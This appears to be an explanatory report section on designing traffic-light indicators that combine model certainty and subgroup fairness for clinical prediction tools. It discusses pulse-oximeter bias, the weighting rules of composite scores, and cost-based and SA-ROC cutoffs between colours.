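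The simplest signal is how well the model has performed for other patients in her group. It could warn staff about this error if the hospital had checked the model's missed cases by race. But it would show the same colour for every Black patient on the ward, including one whose oxygen level came from an arterial blood sample. If the model is wrong for 20% of a group and 10% of everyone else, an amber light for the whole group would appear beside four correct predictions for every wrong one.

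Past performance is also hard to measure in small groups. If a model makes four errors in 40 patients, the observed error rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. The group could be among the best served in the hospital or among the worst, and the colour might depend on chance. With 40 errors in 400 patients, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%. Only patients who deteriorate count towards the rate of missed cases, so if 7% deteriorate, the hospital needs about 570 patients from the group to have 40 such cases. Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics are rarely reported with confidence intervals, so a green light could mean either that there is no gap or that there are too few patients to tell.

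The choice of measure can create a gap too. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts death in intensive care. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of deaths flagged with the share of flags that are right, was 0.61 overall and 0.45 for Black patients. This measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, against 13% of all patients, so part of the difference may come from the lower death rate rather than worse predictions. The ordinary area under the curve differed less, at 0.89 overall and 0.86 for Black patients. Still, a statistical test found that the model performed better for white than for Black patients.

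Finally, a model can perform about equally across groups and still perform poorly in all of them. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, checked a readmission model in 16 groups and allowed the share of missed cases to differ by up to ten percentage points. Every group passed, so a light based on this test would be green for everyone, even though the model missed between 37% and 41% of readmissions in each group. Matos and colleagues favour a minimum standard for each group over strict equality, and such a standard would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction.

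### Signal 2: the group's share of the training data

A light could instead turn amber if the training data included few people like the patient. This check doesn't need outcome data, so it is easy to compute even for a small group. It would fail for the woman with pneumonia, because the light would be green at a hospital with thousands of Black patients. The error is in her oxygen reading, and adding more patients whose readings have the same error wouldn't correct it.

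In real data, too, a group's representation is a poor guide to how well a model performs for that group. Black patients made up 9% of the intensive care data that Roller and colleagues used, Hispanic patients 3% and Asian patients 2%. The area under the curve was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.91 for Asian patients. The figures for Hispanic and Asian patients are imprecise, but they are no evidence that a larger share of the data brings better predictions.

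When representation matters, distance scores measure it more directly. A woman from a small ethnic group may have the same illness and vital signs as thousands of training patients.

### Signal 3: a change in the recorded attribute

A third test changes the patient's recorded race or sex, keeps every other input the same, and runs the model again. If the predicted risk moves from 12% to 18%, the light turns amber. Unlike the first two signals, this test gives a result for one patient.

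A model with no input for race always passes, because there is nothing to change. The woman with pneumonia would get a green light even though the oximeter reading lowered her predicted risk. Other inputs, such as earlier use of health care, can also carry information about race or income.

A model that fails the test may be better than one that passes. Matos and colleagues describe a study of diabetes prediction in 477,558 people in the UK Biobank. Adding ethnicity to the model increased its net benefit for Asian and Black participants. Yet the test could give an amber light to this model's predictions and a green light to those of the model that ignored ethnicity.

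A more thorough version asks what the prediction would have been if the patient had belonged to another group from the start. Changing sex would then also change height, muscle mass and some blood results. To work out these changes, the designer needs a causal graph, a map of which features influence which others. Roy and colleagues note that this graph is rarely known for health records. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) points out that someone also has to decide which effects are acceptable. For example, it might be acceptable for sex to affect risk through muscle mass but not through delayed referral.

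Roy and colleagues tried a simpler test on artificial data, shifting the features that stood in for a patient's group. The test classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong features, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and nothing in the output showed that it had failed.

### Signal 4: errors among similar patients

The most promising signal is whether the model has been too high or too low for similar patients. Modenesi and colleagues use a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. This gives most weight to features that help to predict the outcome, and it settles in a practical way the question of similarity that holds back individual fairness. Software then divides the patients into "pockets" of similar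 people, and a separate sample of patients shows how the model performs in each one:

local error = average of (predicted − observed) in the pocket

local gap = local error for one group − local error for the other group

They applied this to a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that this understated the needs of Black patients, because less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The audit used 48,784 artificial records based on the original data and converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions.

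The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions and patients had an average of 1.36, so an overall check would miss its errors, which cancelled out across groups. In a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the records, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups, it was too high by 0.19 to 0.72.

Overall, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. The audit found two causes. Black patients were more often in the pocket where the score was too low for both races (49% of their records, against 33% of white patients'), and within that pocket the score underestimated their conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A light could warn about the pocket's general error without using race, but it would need race to account for the extra gap.

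For the woman with pneumonia, an audit like this could compare Black and white patients with similar illness and readings. It would detect the oximeter error if there were enough such patients. Modenesi and colleagues test a gap only if each group has at least 100 records in the pocket and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected events and ten expected non-events. Otherwise they report the pocket as untested. In data on 91,713 intensive care stays, they could compare Black and white patients in only two pockets of their main map. They could not compare Hispanic and white patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals. To avoid misleading users, a traffic-light indicator would need a grey state for comparisons that could not be tested.

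A hospital can assign a new patient to a pocket from their features alone and send predictions in a faulty pocket for review. But the warning still describes an average error, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a pocket. The method also did poorly in simulations where the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. It depends on the recorded outcome too, so an audit of the care score against costs would have missed the problem, because the score predicted costs well.

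### Patients in several groups, or in none on record

Each patient belongs to several groups. Roller and colleagues' intensive care model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. A traffic light based on sex alone or race alone would understate the problem for a Black woman. *FairLogue* (2026) also found gaps in American research data that checks of one attribute at a time had missed.

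Checking every combination soon leaves too few admissions in each group. Adisa had 1,966 admissions of Asian patients in the test data. Dividing them by five age bands, two sexes and four types of insurance gives 40 groups with about 49 admissions each, of which roughly nine would lead to readmission. That is close to the example of 40 patients, where the interval ran from 3% to 24%. If the designer gives each patient the worst colour of any group they belong to, chance findings in small groups will turn many lights amber. Averaging the groups instead may hide the gap for Black women.

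Some patients have no recorded group. Matos and colleagues report an evaluation of the Epic Deterioration Index that divided each group's area under the curve by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1.00 for most groups but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. A light that shows green when no group is recorded would reassure staff about patients for whom the index may predict less well.

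Missing data can itself be a warning. Roller and colleagues also tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency from ambulance records. It found 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% when the patient's age was missing. Methods that learn their own groups, such as Zhong and colleagues' method, don't need race or sex to make a prediction, but a hospital still needs those attributes for at least some patients to check that the method works fairly.

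### Does a warning tied to race or sex inform or stigmatise?

A warning tied to race can be informative when the direction of the error and its remedy are both known, as they are for the oximeter. A note that the reading may be too high in patients with darker skin gives the nurse a reason to ask for an arterial blood sample. The note also refers to skin colour, which is closer to the cause of the error than race is.

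An amber light that means only "less reliable for Black patients" is much less useful because it doesn't show whether the predicted risk is likely to be too high or too low. A doctor might discount a correct alert, and the group the warning was meant to protect would then lose the benefit of the model as well. The light could also suggest that the problem lies with the patient. Modenesi and colleagues caution that recorded race is a social category, and that a gap describes how errors are distributed across recorded groups without explaining why. Experiments are needed to learn how clinicians respond to such warnings.

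Roller and colleagues want subgroup results included in documentation like the leaflet in a medicine packet, so that clinicians know when to override a prediction. They add that "transparency must not become a substitute for fairness". With the care score, for example, the better remedy was to change what the model predicted. When Modenesi and colleagues trained a similar model to predict illness instead of cost, the audit found no gap between Black and white patients in any subgroup it could test, although a small overall gap remained.

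Until a hospital can replace such a model, it could word the warning in terms of clinical features, such as "this score tends to underestimate illness in patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions". In the artificial records, this warning would cover about half of the Black patients' records and a third of the white patients' without mentioning race. But it would omit that the score underestimates illness in the Black patients in this group by a further 0.61 conditions.

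## What is lost when uncertainty and fairness become one score?

A designer who has a certainty score for each patient and a fairness measure for each group can show them separately or merge them into a composite indicator. To merge them, the designer puts both on one scale, decides how much each counts, and combines them into a single number. Each of these choices can change the colour of the light, and a clinician who sees only the colour can't tell what the designer chose.

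Some composites that include fairness grade whole models. De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, score a model on explainability, robustness, performance, fairness and its behaviour when the data change, and then merge the results into one "Trust Factor" for comparing models. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* proposes a simpler index, based on whether a model passes or fails in four areas:

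deficit = 1 − (passes for calibration, fairness, robustness and explainability) ÷ 4

A model that fails only on fairness has a deficit of 0.25, the same as a model that is fair but has no stable report explaining its predictions. To pass on fairness, a model must give positive predictions at similar rates in different groups, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The invented model in the previous section would fail despite its perfect calibration, because it flagged 50% of group A and 10% of group B.

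### Putting both measures on one scale

*The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) examines a precedent, schemes that combine many measures of care into one hospital rating. A scheme can score a hospital on each measure by its distance from the average hospital, by its position in the possible range, or against clinical targets.

The same choice arises on the ward. The woman with pneumonia has an entropy of 0.53, so her certainty is 0.47. If the share of missed deteriorations is ten percentage points higher in women than in men, a designer could subtract that gap from 1, giving women a fairness score of 0.90. Another designer might scale the score so that a 20-point gap gives zero, which puts women at 0.50. The average of her certainty and the fairness score is then 0.69 in the first version and 0.49 in the second. If red starts below 0.50, switching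 from the first version to the second changes her light from amber to red, although nothing about her or the model has changed.

Some schemes lose information by sorting each measure into bands before combining the measures. A British stroke rating gave hospitals 100 points if their median time to clot-dissolving treatment was under 30 minutes, and 90 points for 30 to 40 minutes. Hospitals whose medians were eight minutes apart could therefore score the same, even though a two-second difference at the 30-minute limit changed the score by ten points. Barclay and colleagues suggest a sliding scale between the limits, on which 37 minutes earns 93 points. The pass marks in the cardiology index have the same fault, because ratios of 0.79 and 0.20 both fail.

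### Two patients under four rules

Suppose two invented patients have scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Patient A has a certainty of 0.95 and a fairness of 0.40. Patient B has a certainty of 0.65 and a fairness of 0.70. The light is green from 0.80, amber from 0.50 and red below that. The designer could use any of these rules:

- weighted average = *w* × certainty + (1 − *w*) × fairness
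- geometric mean = √(certainty × fairness)
- minimum = the lower of the two scores
- veto = the average, except that either score below 0.50 turns the light red

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.675, amber | 0.675, amber |
| Geometric mean | 0.62, amber | 0.67, amber |
| Minimum | 0.40, red | 0.65, amber |
| Veto below 0.50 | red | 0.675, amber |

The average gives both patients the same score because A's extra 0.30 of certainty offsets 0.30 less fairness. The geometric mean lowers the score when the two parts are unequal, but only slightly here. With A's certainty at 0.95, the average would turn red only if fairness fell below 0.05. The geometric mean would turn red at a fairness below 0.26, and the minimum at a fairness below 0.50.

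The minimum rule and the veto rule give the same result for each of these two patients but can differ for others. A patient with a certainty of 1.00 and a fairness of 0.65 gets amber under the minimum rule but green under the veto rule, because the average is 0.825 and neither score is low enough to block a green light.

*AgentAudit* (2026), which evaluates AI agents outside medicine, uses a similar rule. It adds up ten weighted scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower, it caps the total at 30, however good the other scores are.

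A strict rule, which turns the light red when any one measure falls below its limit, produces more red lights as the designer adds measures. If each measure independently falls below its limit in 10% of patients, 19% of lights will be red with two measures and 41% with five, and many of those red lights would be false.

The two patients also need different responses. Suppose A is a Black man with a predicted risk of 2%. All versions of the model agree on it, but the hospital has found that the pulse oximeter error makes the model miss too many deteriorations in Black patients. He needs an arterial blood sample. For B, the versions give risks from 5% to 30%, so it makes sense to repeat the observations and see the patient again within the hour.

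Averaging the two scores gives amber for both patients. Taking the minimum gives red for A, which is a stronger warning, but it would also give red for a patient with a certainty of 0.40 and a fairness of 0.95. A better rule for combining the scores can prevent false reassurance, but the doctor may still not know from the color whether to check the prediction's certainty or its fairness.

### A wrong diagnosis that passes on average

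The composite of Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, shows how far one component can make up for another. A language model suggested diagnoses for 6,689 hospital cases of cardiovascular disease, and a formula decided whether to accept each one:

score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

The language model gives a rating of its own confidence, which the formula converts to a value between 0.5 and 1. Similarity measures how closely the suggested diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record. The length score is 1 if the diagnosis has 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. The weights and the cutoff depend on the model's rating of its own transparency, meaning how clearly it has explained itself. For high transparency, the weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The formula accepts scores from 0.55 for high transparency,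 0.65 for moderate and 0.70 for low.

A diagnosis of suitable length can be accepted even if it barely resembles the recorded one. With a similarity of 0.10, a confidence value of 0.64 and high transparency, it scores 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.55, which is enough to be accepted. With low transparency, the weights also change, and the same diagnosis scores 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.70. The first result contradicts the paper's statement that high self-ratings cannot compensate for low similarity.

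The paper reports that adjusting the formula reduced overrides, the cases it rejected, from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician made these decisions, so the figures are not evidence about clinicians' reliance on the AI. The formula also requires the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor at the bedside doesn't have yet, and it contains no measure of fairness.

### Who decides what fairness is worth?

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much gain in certainty makes up for a loss in fairness. If certainty counts for three-quarters of the score, a gain of 0.10 in certainty makes up for a loss of 0.30 in fairness. Changing the weight changes which of the two patients appears safer.

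| Weight on certainty | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.54, amber | 0.69, amber |
| 50% | 0.675, amber | 0.675, amber |
| 75% | 0.81, green | 0.66, amber |

Barclay and colleagues similarly point out that a hospital could reach almost any rank under suitable weights. An American composite of patient safety originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because more common incidents counted for more, regardless of how much harm each one did. NHS England weighted the questions in its patient experience score equally because it had no objective basis for other weights, although it had none for equal weights either. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, a review of 390 publications, traces similar concerns to the British hospital star ratings of 2001, where different methods could produce significantly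 different rankings.

A designer could use data to choose the weights that best predict whether the model is wrong. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) did this for a later formula, which decides whether a prediction can be used without human review. The formula gives 60% of the weight to the model's confidence, 24% to the quality of its explanation, and 16% to agreement with clinical guidelines. These weights came from a search that used no outcome data. When the researchers repeated the search with outcome data, all the weight went to confidence. They kept the original weights as a statement of policy and said that the data did not support them.

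Weights chosen this way would count fairness only as far as it helps to predict errors. A hospital might want to be more cautious, for instance because a group has received worse care in the past. It can't determine from data alone how much weight to give that caution relative to certainty, so somebody has to choose the figure and defend it.

### Adding a group's score to a patient's

Certainty can differ for every patient, while a fairness score based on past performance is the same for everyone in a group. The later study by Yu and colleagues has no fairness component, but it shows how one component can dominate a composite score when it varies much more than the others. They tested their formula on 1,000 intensive care patients, using a model that predicted whether each would stay longer than 72 hours. The standard deviation of confidence was 0.113, against 0.011 for explanation quality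 and 0.004 for guideline agreement. The formula made the same decision as a simple confidence cutoff for 99.4% of the patients. It also let through 141 of the model's 222 errors, because confidence was high for those predictions and the other two components did not identify them as errors.

A group fairness score would act in a similar way. With equal weights and green starting at 0.80, a patient gets a green light only if:

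certainty ≥ 1.60 − fairness

In a group with a fairness of 0.70, a green light requires a certainty of 0.90. In patient A's group, where fairness is 0.40, it requires 1.20, which is impossible, so nobody in that group could get a green light, however good the evidence for an individual prediction. When Yu and colleagues doubled their penalty for poor explanations, a similar limit meant that no prediction could be used without review in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

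Within each group, such a composite score is a certainty light with a different cutoff. It gives patients in a badly served group more warnings but doesn't help identify which of their predictions are wrong. If the model's confident predictions are as accurate in that group as elsewhere, the stricter cutoff only adds false warnings.

A small change in a shared component can also change many colours at once. In the same study, correcting how the software filled in missing values raised one model's explanation score from 0.30 to 0.40, and the share of predictions that passed rose from 52.1% to 60.1%. A hospital that recalculated a small group's fairness every few months could see similar shifts by chance. Simulations cited by Barclay and colleagues suggest that chance would move about 30% of American hospitals to a different star rating from one year to the next.

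The rule for combining the scores also affects how many predictions pass a given cutoff. Yu and colleagues compared their weighted sum with a weighted product. At the original cutoff, 76.5% of predictions passed with the sum and 55.5% with the product. When the same number passed with each rule, they were the same predictions, which is unsurprising when only one component varies much. A designer who replaces a weighted sum with a weighted product therefore has to reset the cutoffs as well.

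### One cause counted twice, or not at all

Suppose a model gives most patients a certainty score of 0.90 and a fairness score of 0.90, but its training data included few people from one ethnic group. Versions of the model disagree about patients from that group, so their certainty score falls to 0.60. The model has also made more errors for the group, so their fairness score falls to 0.60. The average of the two scores drops from 0.90 to 0.60, although both fell for the same reason. If only certainty had fallen, the average would be 0.75.

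The extra penalty is justified only if fairness adds information that the certainty score lacks. A hospital could test this by comparing patients with the same certainty score. If the model is wrong more often for patients in the affected group, the group's record adds information. If not, the certainty score already reflects the lack of data. This test would probably detect the oximeter error, because that error does not lower the certainty score.

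Double counting can also hide in the algebra. In the 2026 formula, a good explanation raises the trust score and lowers the cutoff that the score has to reach. With *C* for confidence, *E* for explanation quality and *S* for guideline agreement, the rule is:

0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.5 + 0.2(1 − *E*)

Moving the terms with *E* to the left gives:

0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70

So the explanation's real weight is 0.44, although the trust score lists it as 0.24. Yu and colleagues set out this rearrangement themselves, but a hospital that looked only at the listed weights would misjudge the weighting it had agreed to.

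Missing data cause the opposite problem, because many hospital schemes average whatever measures are available. Barclay and colleagues report that in 2015, 87% of specialty hospitals in the American scheme received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals. Specialty hospitals report fewer measures, and it is unclear how much of the difference reflects better care. This effect could be dangerous in a composite score for patients. If nobody had recorded patient A's ethnicity, his fairness score would drop out, the average would rest only on his certainty of 0.95, and his light would turn from amber to green.

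### The case for one score

A nurse with eight patients has little time to compare several signals for each one, and the screen may already show a colour for risk. A single score is quicker to read, and the ward can sort patients by it. *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework*, which concerns the quality of children's care, argues that composite scores are easy to communicate to different audiences. It also argues that one or two measures are a poor guide to overall quality, because performance on one predicts little about performance on another. To set the formula, the hospital also has to write down a trade-off that staff would otherwise make differently from shift to shift.

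One light is enough when every warning leads to the same response. If ward policy has a nurse examine the patient whenever the light is amber or red, the nurse doesn't need to know the cause first. Even then, using the lower of the two scores is better than averaging them, because an average can let a high score on one measure hide a warning from the other.

The argument is weaker when the responses differ, as they do for A and B. Merging two measures loses little information if they rise and fall together, and the most if they are only weakly related. *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework* gives this weak relationship as a reason for merging them.

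Uncertainty alone can be hard to summarise in one number. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that makes language models defer medical exam questions to a human when they are unsure. The method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 23 to 33 percentage points, but it was no better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. A score that averaged the two results could have shown an overall improvement even though the ranking had not improved. Hossain and colleagues also found that a "trustworthiness index" depended on the chosen threshold and largely repeated a standard measure. They treated the index as secondary and based their main conclusions about when the models should defer on seven separate measures.

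### Two lights, or one light with a reason

The simplest alternative is to show two lights, one for the model's certainty about this patient and one for its record in the patient's group. With the same cutoffs, patient A gets green and red while patient B gets two ambers, so clinicians can see the difference that the average hid.

The second light takes up space and attention, and with the risk colour, each patient would have three colours. It would also be the same for every patient in a group, so staff might soon stop looking at it. A hospital could show the second light only when staff need to take a specific action in response.

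Another design keeps one light as a quick warning, sets it by the lower score, and adds a short reason and a suggested action for the nurse. For A, the screen could show "Red: oxygen reading may be too high in darker skin. Consider arterial sample." For B, it could show "Amber: estimate varies between 5% and 30%. Repeat observations."

In the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, experts wanted to know why chest X-ray software had flagged a finding, how certain it was, and where it was likely to fail. The study suggests that when the software gives no explanation, users are pushed to accept or reject its answer without a reason they could defend. The experts were stating preferences, which don't show that displaying an explanation improves decisions.

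Software can generate such reasons by recording which component lowered the score. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in wireless networks and, when the composite confidence is low, shows a human reviewer which components caused it. The system's final answers were correct in 96% of cases regardless of the level of agreement behind them, so a low score identified difficult cases more than wrong answers. On a ward, the lowest-scoring component may also not be the real cause. When a group is missing from the training data, certainty and fairness both fall, and it is more useful to report that the model was trained on few patients like this one.

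Hospitals could also leave fairness out of the traffic light for each patient and use it to decide what the model is allowed to do. Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach for explanation quality. A review of the whole system would set the hospital's acceptable error rate, and calibrated confidence would be used to decide individual cases. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) similarly argue that trust should be a judgment about what a system may do at a given level of evidence, not a general rating.

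For patient A, such a rule could depend on the direction of the error. The oximeter error makes predicted risks too low, so low predictions are more doubtful than high ones. The hospital could keep acting on the model's alerts for Black patients but stop using a low predicted risk as a reason to check on them less often.

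## Where should the cutoffs between the colours lie?

The cutoffs determine how many predictions staff stop to check and how many errors go unchecked. A hospital can set them by weighing the burden of checking against the harm from unchecked errors. A designer could instead choose round numbers, such as 0.80 for the start of green and 0.50 for the start of amber. Designers also use percentiles, conventions or the best result on test data, which leave this trade-off unstated.

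### A cutoff based on costs

Reviewing a prediction takes staff time, and it helps only if the prediction is wrong and the reviewer notices. Let *e* be the chance that the prediction is wrong, *H* the harm of an error that nobody corrects, *r* the share of errors that review catches, and *R* the cost of a review. Review is worth its cost when:

*e* × *H* × *r* > *R*, or *e* > *R* ÷ (*H* × *r*)

Suppose an error does 50 times as much harm as the burden of a review, and review catches 80% of errors. Green should then end at a 1 ÷ (50 × 0.8) = 2.5% chance of error.

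The formula above adapts a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites it as early work on when a classifier should abstain. Under Chow's rule, a system withholds its answer if the chance of error exceeds the cost of withholding it divided by the cost of an error. The formula above gives the same result if the reviewer catches every error, and the cutoff would then be 2%. Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

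Doubling the harm halves the cutoff, as the table shows.

| Harm of an error, in reviews | End of green if review catches 80% | End of green if review catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.25% |

If staff treat the woman with pneumonia as stable and the model is well calibrated, her 12% risk is also the chance that they are wrong. She would get a green light in the top row and a warning in all the others.

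With a ratio of 50, one error counts as much as 50 reviews, which is a little over eight hours of nursing time if each review takes a nurse ten minutes. Most hospitals would probably consider a missed deterioration worse than that, but with a ratio of 1,000, very few predictions would be safe enough to be marked green.

The harm also depends on the direction of the error. A false prediction of deterioration might be only twice as burdensome as a review, which puts the cutoff at a 62.5% chance of error. Predictions of deterioration could be wrong more often than right and still not need a separate check, because staff who act on them see the patient anyway.

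The share of errors that review catches is easy to overestimate. A radiologist might find 80% of all cancers but only 40% of those that the software missed, because both tend to miss the same faint ones. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models mammography workflows in which software settles some examinations by itself. Its calculations did not match results from real readings when they treated the software's scores and the radiologists' as unrelated. Reviewers can also overturn correct predictions. If they overturn 1% of them, and each such mistake does as much harm as an uncorrected error, green should end at 3.7% instead of 2.5%.

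Red needs its own calculation because it calls for a different response. Suppose amber means that a nurse repeats the observations, which costs 1 and catches 80% of errors, while red means that a doctor examines the patient, which costs 3 and catches 95%. The doctor costs 2 more and catches another 15% of errors. If a missed error costs 50, red should start where the chance of error is 2 ÷ (50 × 0.15), or about 27%.

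All of this requires knowing the chance that a prediction is wrong, which distance scores and composite indicators don't provide. To estimate it, the designer first has to count how often predictions with similar scores turned out to be wrong.

### Percentiles, conventions and test scores

A percentile cutoff avoids this work. Van Daalen and colleagues advise against generic thresholds, but their traffic light changes colour at the median and the 75th percentile. If new patients resemble the training patients, about half get green and a quarter get red, whether the model is wrong for 2% or 20% of the new patients.

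Other limits are conventions. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a set of tests for models before deployment. The tests allow the area under the curve to differ by up to 0.05 between groups and require that small changes to the inputs reverse fewer than 5% of decisions. The researchers describe these limits as starting values that users should adjust. The choice of limit can decide whether a model passes. In their artificial dataset, small changes reversed 6.4% of decisions on average, and the model failed at the 5% limit but would have passed at 7.5%.

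A designer can also choose the cutoff that scores best on test data, for example the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a reliability light, sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions that get a warning, and specificity is the share of correct ones that stay green. Maximising their sum implicitly weighs missed errors against needless reviews, and the weight depends on how common errors are. If 70 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, one percentage point of sensitivity is 0.7 predictions and one point of specificity is 9.3, so a missed error counts as much as 13 needless reviews. For a better model with 10 wrong predictions in 1,000, a missed error counts as much as 99, even though nobody has judged errors to be more harmful.

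The best cutoff on the test data also owes something to chance, so it will usually do a little worse on new patients.

### Error rate against the share of cases accepted

A more informative approach is to plot the error rate at every possible cutoff. The designer ranks predictions from most to least certain and calculates the error rate among accepted predictions as the system accepts more of them. Researchers call this plot an accuracy-coverage curve, where coverage means the share of cases accepted, not the coverage of conformal prediction sets. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

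| Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Average error rate | Error rate in the last group added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 3% |
| 800 | 30 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 35% |

The last two columns lead to different cutoffs. If review is worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of error, the system should accept only the first 400 predictions, because the next 200 have an error rate of 3%. A hospital that instead capped the average error rate at 2.5% could accept about 660. The last 60 of those would have a 10% chance of error, but the safer predictions ranked above them would keep the average low. A promise that "97.5% of green lights are right" can therefore be true even when the green lights nearest the cutoff need review.

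### Two cancer-screening models and a 100% target

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SA-ROC, a method developed at Massachusetts General Hospital. Clinicians first choose what share of positive predictions and what share of negative predictions must be right. The software then tests every score in the hospital's own data as a possible cutoff. High scores that meet the first target form a "rule-in safe zone", low scores that meet the second form a "rule-out safe zone", and the AI may act alone in both. A person must review cases in the "gray zone" between them. Each target applies to the average of a zone, so predictions for patients at its edge can be right less often than the target requires.

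Kim and colleagues measure the remaining work with this formula:

gray zone area = share of healthy patients not ruled out × share of ill patients not ruled in

Two simulated models had the same area under the curve (0.960), but their gray zone areas at a 100% target were 0.709 and 0.344. The scores of ill and healthy patients overlapped more widely in the first model.

They then compared two commercial products, both cleared by the American regulator, on 1,000 screening mammograms that included 400 cancers.

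| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.928 | 0.882 |
| Healthy women ruled out at a 100% target | 167 | 290 |

AI 1 was better overall at ranking cancers above healthy cases, and its gray zone shrank faster at targets below 95%. But when the rule-out zone had to contain no cancers, AI 2 cleared 123 more women than AI 1 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150).

With a 100% target, the rule-out zone has to end at the lowest score the model gave to any cancer, so one badly scored cancer sets the cutoff for everyone. The area under the curve averages over all 400 cancers, so a single one can change it by no more than 0.0025. AI 1 gave at least one cancer a lower score than it gave to most of the healthy women.

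In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making*, a summary from the same hospital group, Burns (2026) calls AI 1, the model with the better metrics, less safe under the strictest requirement. This could mislead, because AI 1 did not miss more cancers than AI 2. Neither model's rule-out zone contained a cancer, but AI 1 left more images of healthy women for radiologists to read.

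The reversal is also fragile, since it depends on one cancer for each product. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs near 100% rest on very few cases and that their confidence intervals may not fully reflect this. They calculated the intervals by resampling the same 400 cancers, which can't account for a new patient whose cancer scores lower than all of them. If future cancers resemble these 400, the next one has a 1 in 401 chance of doing so, and a 100% target on test data would therefore miss about one cancer in 400 in practice.

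SA-ROC can also choose the cutoffs using values set by the hospital. The hospital gives a value to each kind of correct answer, each kind of error and each review, and the software finds the cutoffs with the highest total. When the values were set to make a missed cancer unacceptable, AI 1 got the highest total by ruling out nobody. But AI 1 could rule out 167 women in this dataset without missing a cancer, so a correct rule-out was presumably given no more value than a review.

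### When the data can't settle the matter

Suppose 10 of 400 predictions near a proposed cutoff were wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%, so we can't tell from these data whether these patients belong in green or amber.

RISED gives such cases the verdict "inconclusive". It calculates a 95% confidence interval for a measure by resampling the test patients. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the limit, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and is inconclusive if the interval straddles it. In the artificial dataset, with 2,000 test patients, the area under the curve differed by 0.059 between the best and worst groups. This is above the limit of 0.05, but the interval ran from 0.042 to 0.066, so the verdict was inconclusive.

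Real data gave the same result for a diabetes model with 820 test patients, where the interval for the gap ran from 0.037 to 0.141 and one of the groups had only about 49 people. A wide interval doesn't always prevent a verdict. A heart disease model failed even though its interval ran from 0.248 to 0.718, because the lower end was still far above the limit. The gap between the best and worst of many small groups also tends to look larger than it is, because chance raises some groups' results and lowers others'.

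RISED evaluates whole models, but the same rule could determine when a fairness light turns grey. Bellibatlu and colleagues take an inconclusive verdict to mean that the test needs more patients. Finding enough patients from a small ethnic group at one hospital could take years.

### Two patients on either side of a line

With cutoffs at 2.5% and 27%, a prediction with a 2.4% chance of error gets a green light and one with a 2.6% chance gets amber, even though they are almost equally reliable. A prediction with a 26% chance of error also gets amber, despite being ten times as likely to be wrong as the one at 2.6%.

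Patients near a line can also change colour for no clinical reason. When Bellibatlu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs in the artificial dataset, up to 10.1% of yes-or-no decisions changed, mostly for patients near the cutoff. RISED also measures how many patients switch sides when the cutoff moves within a range of 10% to 90%. At most 9.8% switched in the diabetes model, whose inputs included a blood sugar test, compared with 64.2% in a heart disease model based on a telephone survey without questions about blood pressure and cholesterol. These figures are extreme, because few hospitals would move a cutoff from 50% to 10%, but they suggest that fewer patients fall near the line when a model has good inputs.

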